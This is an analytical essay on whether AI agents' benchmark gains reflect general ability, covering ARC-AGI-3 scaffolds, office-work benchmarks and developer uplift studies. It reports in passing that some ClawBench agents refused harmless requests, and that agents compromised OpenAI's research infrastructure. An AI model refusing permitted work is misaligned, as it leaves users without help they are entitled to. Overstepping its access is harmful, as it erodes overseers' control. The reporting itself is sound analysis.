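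METR's November report included two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America quotes METR as describing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". The article also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The two statements conflict unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. METR's wording is the better guide because it distinguishes newer models from older ones, and it suggests real progress from a low starting point.

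In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program can decide whether such an argument is good, so the test relies on human ratings. In September, METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 on a collection of rated conceptual arguments called LMCA, which may be the same task. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

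*TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly tested how well models choose research by giving them 92 pairs of proposals and comparing their choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

With only 92 pairs, the best model's 60% agreement with the experts is weak evidence that any model had useful judgment. That score means matching the experts on about 55 pairs, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Because several models were tested, the chance that at least one would score that high by luck is greater. The gap between the best model and people is larger than chance would easily explain. Still, the experts' labels record what they preferred, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

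*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares over 90,000 proposals by AI agents with human research papers in four areas, including code generation and automated research. It scores how closely the agents' proposals, as a group, match what human researchers in each area work on. The proposals scored well below the level that human papers from 2026 reached when compared with one another.

That score has a weakness, because an original idea also fails to match what other people are doing. The study partly addresses this by having experts review proposals without knowing which came from AI. They rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in how likely the ideas were to succeed. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper received the lowest ratings. Reviewers may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, and they were predicting success, not observing it. Even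 so, the results are consistent with the unusual ideas being mostly poor, rather than opportunities that people had missed.

Agents do research much better once somebody has chosen the question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing a study is not a checkable task, so the better designs are evidence that skill carries over to some work that needs human judgment. They also mention a rival analysis, according to which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. The two findings may be compatible, since choosing the next experiment within a project is closer to designing a study than to choosing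 what to study.

If skill at checkable tasks reflected a general ability, the models that are best at them should also have the best judgment. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests this with TASTE-BENCH (unrelated to TASTE), in which models choose between two ways of continuing a task. It compares 11 models' scores on this benchmark with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to grade software repairs. A correlation of 1 would mean the two scores rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no connection. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so the true connection could be very strong or almost absent. On engineering questions alone, where one might expect the closest match, the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.79. GPT-5.5 came eighth in software repair and second in judgment, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came fifth in software repair and tenth in judgment.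 The results suggest some connection, but not one close enough for an employer to rely on coding scores when choosing an agent for work that needs judgment.

### Ordinary computer and office work

Most people's work involves neither repairing software nor choosing what to research. *OSWORLD 2.0* contains 108 tasks done on an ordinary computer, in areas such as research, creative production, business and personal services. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld.

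In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following instructions in a PDF. It has to find the right amount among untidy receipts, search an email account and a bank website for evidence of the order, and get employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can explain, so the agent has to notice it and ask.

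Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the original OSWorld but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks, the best result of any model in the study. GPT-5.5 leveled off near 13%. METR's curve for the older Claude Opus 4.6 predicts success on about 77% of software tasks that take a person 1.6 hours. The time a task takes people is therefore a poor general guide to what agents can do on a computer. Task length still matters, because agents completed almost none of the longest tasks, but they also often failed at tasks that people found easy.

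The agents did a good deal of useful work in the tasks they failed. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit. If it got full credit for the tasks it completed, it earned about 43% of the credit on the rest. Work that is only partly correct can still be unacceptable, as an expense claim with that many errors would be. Opus 4.8 could usually operate the software. The typical mistakes were forgetting a condition, missing new information, guessing instead of asking the user and not checking the result. The agents put less than 7% of their effort into finding and fixing their own errors.

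These failures look like poor judgment, but most of the scoring was automatic, and model-based grading contributed only 11.5% of the total. Agents can therefore do badly even on tasks that a program can mark, if they have to work out for themselves what the result should be. Companies can also improve agents by building many similar tasks and training on the automatic scores. The models in the study are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so some of that improvement may already have happened.

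Real websites add further obstacles. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs. To prevent real purchases, they blocked the final request the agent's browser sent and compared its contents with those of a person's request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 33.3% of tasks, Qwen 3.5 in 26.1% and GPT-5.4 in 6.5%.

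These scores are not a reliable ranking of general ability. Many websites blocked the agents as suspected bots, partly because they typed unnaturally or did not move the mouse as people do. Some agents refused harmless requests for safety reasons or stopped just before the final step. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored almost three times as high as GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 also did the grading, but human reviewers gave it a slightly higher score than it gave itself (34.6%), so favoritism does not explain its lead. The results show that agents could not yet run errands online. They are weaker evidence of whether the agents understood the errands, and websites could remove part of the problem by admitting agents, without any improvement in the models.

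Two benchmarks of paid work give conflicting results. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, from law to nursing. Experienced professionals compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by a person in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4, which completed 6.5% of the tasks in ClawBench, won or tied 83% of these comparisons.

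The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent at launch produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. That figure is more than a year old and predates every 2026 model, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

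The contrast comes partly from the difference in age and partly from the design of the tests. People judge the results in both, so the need for human judgment can't explain it. GDPval gives the model a clear request and all the material it needs at the start, and the typical task takes a professional about a day. The freelance projects took people nearly 29 hours on average, often involved specialized design software, and had to be good enough to deliver as a whole. The GDPval results, along with the study designs that Hall and Myers tested, suggest that agents can do well on work that only a person can assess if someone has already defined the task.

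### A lasting gap or a lag

People who expect AGI soon can accept all these shortfalls and argue that open-ended work is only lagging behind benchmarks. If so, agents will be able to do in offices next year what they do on benchmarks today. The other possibility is that some of the gap will last because companies have no good way to train the missing skills.

OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon for delegated research of about 54 minutes in March 2026, by the same calculation that gave 2 hours 20 minutes in October. On METR's tasks, the best models had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025 and two hours that April. Delegated research was therefore roughly 13 months behind the benchmark in March 2026 and 18 months behind in October. The apparent five-month increase in the lag could easily be an error, because the March horizon is shorter than any task in the bands used to calculate it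 and the change in the mix of tasks affects both figures, but a lag of a year or more is better supported.

From March to October, the horizon on delegated work doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's benchmark. If both rates continued for a year, the horizon on delegated work would grow more than fivefold, but the benchmark horizon would go from about 11 times as long to about 22 times. Naam could therefore be right that the gap is growing, even if agents are getting better at real work very quickly. When agents can do a given job matters more to an employer than the size of this gap.

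There is good evidence that success carries over after a lag when someone other than the agent sets the goal. Success on delegated research rose sharply within seven months, METR's ratings of test designs improved within a year, and agents went from failing most tasks in the original OSWorld to completing most of them. The failures in *OSWORLD 2.0* also look like ones companies can train agents to avoid.

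There isn't yet a trend in AI's ability to choose the goal from which to calculate a lag. Hall and Myers found that the newest models mostly failed to improve on an expert's choice of questions, and the claim that AI already has better experimental taste than experts concerns a narrower skill. A lasting gap is more plausible here because feedback on these choices is slow and scarce. The gap might still close if a model learned from the long record of past research to predict which directions succeed, or acquired judgment as a side effect of doing many long projects.

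Agents' success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks offers a simple test of whether the gap between checkable and open-ended work is only a lag. If the horizon on delegated work keeps doubling every five months, agents should complete about 62% of those tasks without help by October 2027. If it starts doubling as fast as METR's horizon, they should complete about 71%. If the rate is still near 35% by then, on a similar mix of tasks, that would be strong evidence that the gap is more than a lag.

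## Whether the ability lies in the model or in its tools

An agent's score reflects how a model performs with a scaffold, tools and a budget. If the same model does much worse without them, it is unclear whether the score is evidence of general ability in the model.

One answer is to judge the model together with its tools, just as employers don't think less of an accountant for using a spreadsheet. Burnell and colleagues take roughly this view when they recommend testing the whole system. The opposite answer is that a setup built for one kind of task shows its builders' skill. If the owner of the online shop had given the repair agent a checklist that included "if a product page crashes, look for a division by zero", almost any model would have found the bug, and most of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the checklist.

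The ability lies in the model in some setups and in the tools in others, and two comparisons help to tell which. Testers can test the same model in different setups, which measures how much its score depends on the setup. They can also test different models in the same setup. If every model does well in an elaborate setup, the setup accounts for most of the performance. If strong models do well and weak ones fail, the strong models are contributing something that the setup doesn't provide.

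### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 suits these comparisons because testers have run the same models on it in several setups. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 original games, 25 of them public. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path, so the player has to plan routes that let ghosts hold switches open.

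The score for each completed level is roughly:

(*h*/*a*)²

Here *h* is the number of moves a typical successful human tester needed, and *a* is the number the agent needed. An agent that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 scores 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A total of 63% could therefore come from an agent that finished every level with about 26% more moves than people, or from one that matched people on most levels and failed the hardest ones.

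The foundation says humans can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What the adapted setup changed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The adapted setup changed what the model could remember but gave it no hints about the games.

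OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official setup, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. If it had worked out what the ghosts do but hadn't written it down, it would have to work it out again on the next move. The setup also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 42 boards of 4,096 cells each.

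When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now reports results from a similar adapted setup beside the standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed comparison, for the model that OpenAI released in September:

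| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,100 | about $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $40,700 | about $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,200 | about $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $49,800 | about $23,500 |

The adapted setup cost less at every level of effort, so its higher scores can't be due to a larger budget. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have had little private reasoning to keep, yet its score still rose by more than 60 points. Much of that gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game.

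The setup can't have produced the 99.9% alone, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features in July and reached only 38.3%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore draws a stronger conclusion than these figures support.

The adapted setup is also closer to the human tests in one important way, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. In the standard setup, a model loses its reasoning after every move and has to rely on the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win even under those conditions, which is a reasonable thing to test. However, losing 30 points this way is better evidence of poor note-taking than of an inability to learn a new game.

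François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that are available to any customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out setups custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He concedes that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

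### The same setup with different models

Scores also rose steeply when the setup stayed much the same and the model changed:

| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% (setup not stated) |
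| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard score for Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize lists the model at 97.7% without naming the setup, presumably the adapted one. The score for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Between July and September, OpenAI's score in the standard setup rose by 55 points. Changing the setup added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for GPT-6 Astra, so the new model made a larger difference than the setup. The comparison between companies is less certain, because The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the official test of GPT-5.6 Sol used an older connection that lacked features Claude's connection already had.

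The adapted scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from different games, and ARC Prize has been inconsistent about which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the private games significantly harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy says the public games are harder than the private set it uses for these scores. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than on the private ones, which fits the paper's account. If the paper is right, the adapted scores understate how much better GPT-6 Astra is.

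### Setups built for the benchmark

The foundation has published a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying a human player's moves. The program needs no intelligence, so a perfect score on those games can come entirely from the work of the people who built the setup.

Most setups are much less extreme. The foundation hired researchers to build general scaffolds using only three of the public games, then tried these scaffolds on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a scaffold from Duke University. On another, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such scaffolds doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. That is too strong, because the Duke scaffold carried over to some games its builders hadn't used, including the one with the 97.1% score, though not to others.

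In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a smaller change to an ordinary coding agent, which could write files and run Python. They added a log of every board, move and result that the agent could search with code. Across three models, the log raised scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 points. With it, Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4%.

Subtracting the log's contribution leaves Opus 4.6 with between 21% and 27% as an ordinary coding agent, compared with 0.5% in the official test. The comparison is rough because the games and the limits on moves differed. Still, Opus 4.6 could learn more from an unfamiliar game than its official score suggested.

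The same log also helped in NetHack, an old dungeon game that can last more than 10,000 moves, where scores were up to 2.2 times those of the agent without the log. A setup that helps in two such different games probably contains little knowledge of either. But Fox and colleagues designed the setup for long games of exploration, so the result doesn't show that it would help with office work.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report an even higher score with a scaffold that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test them against past moves and use them to plan. Part of the score comes from rerunning any game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80 with Fable 5 and keeping the higher result. Keeping the better of two runs can raise scores a great deal even with a single model. An agent equally likely to score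 0 or 100 averages 50 on one run, but 75 if the tester keeps the better of two.

A smaller model can also score well with an elaborate setup. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% in the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a compressed open model on one graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Several smaller models on ARC Prize's results list score under 6%, but Frieder's model isn't on that list, so it is unknown how much the setup contributed. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single one.

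### More steps

A setup also includes a limit on how long the agent may work. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Odysseys* on 200 long web tasks, many of them based on people's real browsing histories. In one task, the agent has to find ten knee surgeons in New York, confirm on each surgeon's own page that they do certain operations, fill in a spreadsheet and leave all ten pages open. A task counts as a success only if another model judges that the agent met every requirement. Those judgments matched human ones for about 93% of the runs that people checked.

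Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks with a limit of 100 steps, which took about half an hour and cost about $2.50 per task. With 200 steps, it completed 76.5%. The model and its tools were the same, so the score under the original limit was well below what the agent could achieve.

In Jang and colleagues' tests, extra steps helped only a model that could keep working toward the goal. On 76 hard tasks, Opus 4.6 had completed about 10% by step 100 and 64.5% by step 200. Qwen-3.5-9B, a much weaker model, had completed one task by step 100 and completed no more after that. It usually stopped before reaching the limit, often after switching between tabs without making progress. Qwen's results make it unlikely that more steps help simply by giving an agent more chances to stumble on a solution.

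Some of Opus 4.6's failures had little to do with the 200-step limit. Even if every run that reached it had eventually succeeded, the success rate would have been 86%. While planning a birthday weekend in New York, the agent spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and never wrote the summary the user had requested. More steps might not have fixed that, because the agent had given too little attention to finishing.

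### Answers without written reasoning

Written reasoning works partly like a notepad, since a model can build on what it has already written. A study from June 2026 measured the time horizons of models that had to answer without written reasoning. Those horizons doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's agents. At those rates, time horizons grow about fourfold in two years without written reasoning and about sixteenfold for the agents.

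The tasks are too different for the figures to show that about half of the agents' doublings came from better models and the other half from written reasoning, tools and scaffolds, as a direct comparison would suggest. METR's agents can run a program, read the error and try again, while a model that has to answer immediately can attempt only questions that fit into a single reply. Even if such a question and a debugging task each take a person an hour, one may be much harder for a model than the other. Progress could also be faster on one kind of task for reasons unrelated to tools.

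The comparison also removes several things at once, so it can't show whether the agents gained more from writing out their reasoning or from running code. A better test would give the same models the same questions with and without each aid. The slower doubling still suggests that models are improving even without these aids.

### When dependence on the setup matters

The more a setup contains answers or strategies for a particular task, the more an agent's dependence on it weakens the case for general ability. The replayed moves contain everything the player needs. A scaffold with instructions for working out ARC-AGI-3 games contains less, and how much less depends on whether it helps with games its builders never saw. In both cases, the builders' work accounts for some of the score.

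Retained reasoning and compaction contain nothing about any game and only let a model use what it has already worked out, so they don't weaken the case in this way. They don't solve the separate problem of lasting memory, since an agent that remembers its last 200 moves may still learn nothing it can use next month.

A higher step limit is also harmless if the agent uses the extra steps to finish its work rather than to try possibilities at random. ARC-AGI-3's scoring penalizes random attempts by counting moves, and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in the adapted setup used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A cost of $17,000 or more for the whole test could make an agent impractical, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks the ability.

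Code interpreters are harder to classify. They are useful for many kinds of work, and an agent often has to use them to make its own tools. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with Fox and colleagues' log, the model wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then others for fighting and predicting patrols' movements. Nobody had supplied those programs, so the skill in writing them was the model's. But the human testers couldn't run code, so a score obtained with an interpreter can't show that a model learns as efficiently as an unaided person. The score is evidence about the model and interpreter together, which may be enough for an employer.

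Techniques that start outside a model can also be built into it later. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that writing out reasoning began as an outside technique for getting better answers from GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the same to happen with other general ideas. A model's need for a general-purpose scaffold today is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit.

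Neither comparison can show whether a company has trained its model on many similar games. The effects of that training would be in the model itself, so they would raise its score in every setup. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. While solving a puzzle from an earlier version of the test, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's usual numbering of colors, although nobody had mentioned either. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, which makes practice less useful, but companies had more than five months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra's results to create games of the same general kind.

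In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model's success impressive but said the key question was how robust its new ability was. Marcus expected it to have problems with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize doesn't claim the model is AGI, because the ARC Prize games have fixed rules and definite goals. To find out how much of the ability is general, testers would have to change the kind of task while keeping the model and setup the same.

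## Whether agents speed up people's work and AI research

Measuring how much work people do with agents is a broader test than any benchmark, because real work includes the vague requests, waiting and corrections that benchmarks leave out. If agents have general ability, people who use them should get more done. The size of this gain, called uplift, also matters for forecasts that depend on agents speeding up AI research.

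Uplift, the speedup people get from using agents, is better evidence about how fast people work than about how general the agents' abilities are. Faster chips have also sped up AI research for decades without being intelligent. A large uplift in many unrelated jobs would suggest general ability, but most measurements so far come from programmers and AI researchers.

### Trials with and without AI

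Programmers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups can mislead. To avoid this problem, METR asks developers in its trials to list the tasks they plan to do on their own open-source projects, then randomly allows AI for some tasks and forbids it for others.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. People still quote that result, but it describes the tools of early 2025, when the best model's time horizon was about an hour. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives the results of both:

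| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. In both groups of the second trial, the interval includes the possibility of no effect.

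In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warn that these figures probably understate the speedup from AI. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

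A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back even a few tasks that AI speeds up a lot. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two more that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, so AI makes the developer 2.8 times as fast. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds no effect.

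The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models "cause material acceleration". A speedup is plausible, but Becker and colleagues call their data only very weak evidence of its size.

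METR's next study avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, meaning it gives an already trained model further training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

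The difference is large for two models released at most about four months apart. It isn't comparable with the earlier trials' results, because it measures the gain from using a better agent rather than from having an agent at all. The pilot also used a single task with a clear goal, since a program's speed is easy to measure, and agents do best on tasks of that kind. It counted only active human hours, so any extra time Fable 5 worked while its users were away would not have reduced its advantage.

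A natural experiment suggests that the difference may be much smaller in everyday work. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and most of the developers who had been using it in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8 for about two and a half weeks. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a study of this period by Yining Hua of Harvard. The study found that the amount of work developers got merged into a project's main code barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 had no reliable effect on that amount either, though starting to use a coding agent had raised it far more.

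The two findings are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 used in METR's pilot, so the developers probably lost less than a factor of 1.8. During the two and a half weeks, projects may also have merged a lot of work that developers had started with Fable 5. The most likely reason, though, is that writing code is only one step toward getting it merged. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the result and persuade the project's maintainers to accept it, and a better model may not help much with any of those.

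### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

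The answers differ because people do different tasks once they have AI. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days. The researcher is many times faster on that task, but nobody would have built the dashboard without AI, and the project may hardly need it. Value is the better measure of how much AI speeds up research, though it is harder to estimate.

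Workers may be wrong about either quantity. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI was saving them about a fifth of their time when it was actually slowing them down, an error of about 40 percentage points. METR found signs of similar overestimation in the survey. It could examine the public work of only two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

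The trend in the answers may be more informative than their level. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If people exaggerate by about the same factor each year, the gain grew by about half between 2025 and 2026. But respondents gave all three answers at once, and someone who has just read a lot about AI progress may remember the earlier gain as smaller than it was.

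Records of agents' work don't rely on people's memory, but they also don't show how valuable the work was. METR (2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had actually spent. METR treats these figures as an upper limit on productivity gains. They cover only the tasks people gave to the agent, which are the ones it suits best. Some of those tasks were probably of little value, such as making dashboards.

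### What the laboratories count

AI companies publish figures that are much larger than any of these, but most of them measure activity.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer workdays than people worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, as The Rundown AI reports, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices.

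An agent workday, meaning eight hours of running, isn't equivalent to a human one. An agent often finishes in minutes what takes a person hours, so in eight hours it could produce several days' work, or nothing. One agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then waited 81 turns for a reply, and all of that waiting would have counted as work time.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of output, and experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. But OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, so researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents. OpenAI's most convincing evidence may be that researchers have been asking fewer questions in one of the main channels where they seek technical help, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. This suggests that agents have removed one of many sources of delay.

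OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, which comes closer to measuring the agents' value. The median answer was 40%, though nobody had to make the trade. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this answer implies that 60% of a team with agents does at least as much as the whole team without them, an uplift of about 1.7 (1/0.6). The true figure could be lower, because most teams that lose 40% of their people drop the least important work first and so lose less than 40% of their output.

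Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Merged code is better evidence than written code because somebody has accepted it, but accepted code isn't always useful. A change can also pass its tests without being acceptable. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

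Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code plausibly meant more than a twofold uplift. One common formula, for example, calculates output by multiplying code by other work, each raised to a power equal to its share of the effort. If coding is a third of the effort and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code gives twice the output (8^(1/3) = 2).

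The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. But if every useful piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, that other work limits output. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their useful output, even if code became instant, because the other work would fill all their time. An eightfold increase in code would mean that much of the new code was not useful. One reply to Kwa describes roughly this situation at work, where agents make it easier to try product ideas but good ideas turn up about as often as before. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the argument.

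In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they take people, so large numbers of trivial tasks could not inflate the figure. However, Claude itself provided some of the underlying ratings, and the figure measures how much work Anthropic delegated, not how much sooner the work was finished.

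### How one slow step limits the gain

If agents take over a share *a* of a job and do it *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

If agents do 80 days of a 100-day research project ten times as fast, that part takes 8 days. The other 20 days might not get any shorter, perhaps because a person has to choose between ideas or a training run has to finish. The whole project would then take 28 days, which is only about 3.6 times as fast.

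| Share of the work agents take over | Agents ten times as fast | Agents take no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

After the speed-up, the 20 unchanged days make up 71% of the project. Making the agents another ten times faster would save 7 more days, while halving those 20 days would save 10. OpenAI's warning about bottlenecks in its own research follows the same logic.

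Applying the formula to Anthropic's figure, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast if agents had instantly done the 26% of work that Claude led and helped with nothing else. Any larger speedup in August would have had to come from help with the tasks that people still led. That is quite possible, since a person can lead a task and still have an agent write all the code.

The formula assumes a fixed mix of work, but real teams adjust. When experiments take less time and effort, researchers can run ten and keep the best instead of debating which one to try. This uses some of the agents' extra speed, although researchers usually learn less from the tenth experiment than from the first.

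Agents can also create delays. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. More capable agents may need more such safeguards, and a count of agent workdays does not include the time they take.

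### Whether AI research is already faster

The most direct way to tell whether AI speeds up AI research is to measure how fast the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

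METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two.

The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. These estimates cover only well-specified tasks, so they don't show that models are improving twice as fast at open-ended work.

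METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a pace of about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), in line with the forecasters' figure. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the estimate that includes other developers, and about 1.1 and 2.5 for the lowest and highest of the alternative analyses.

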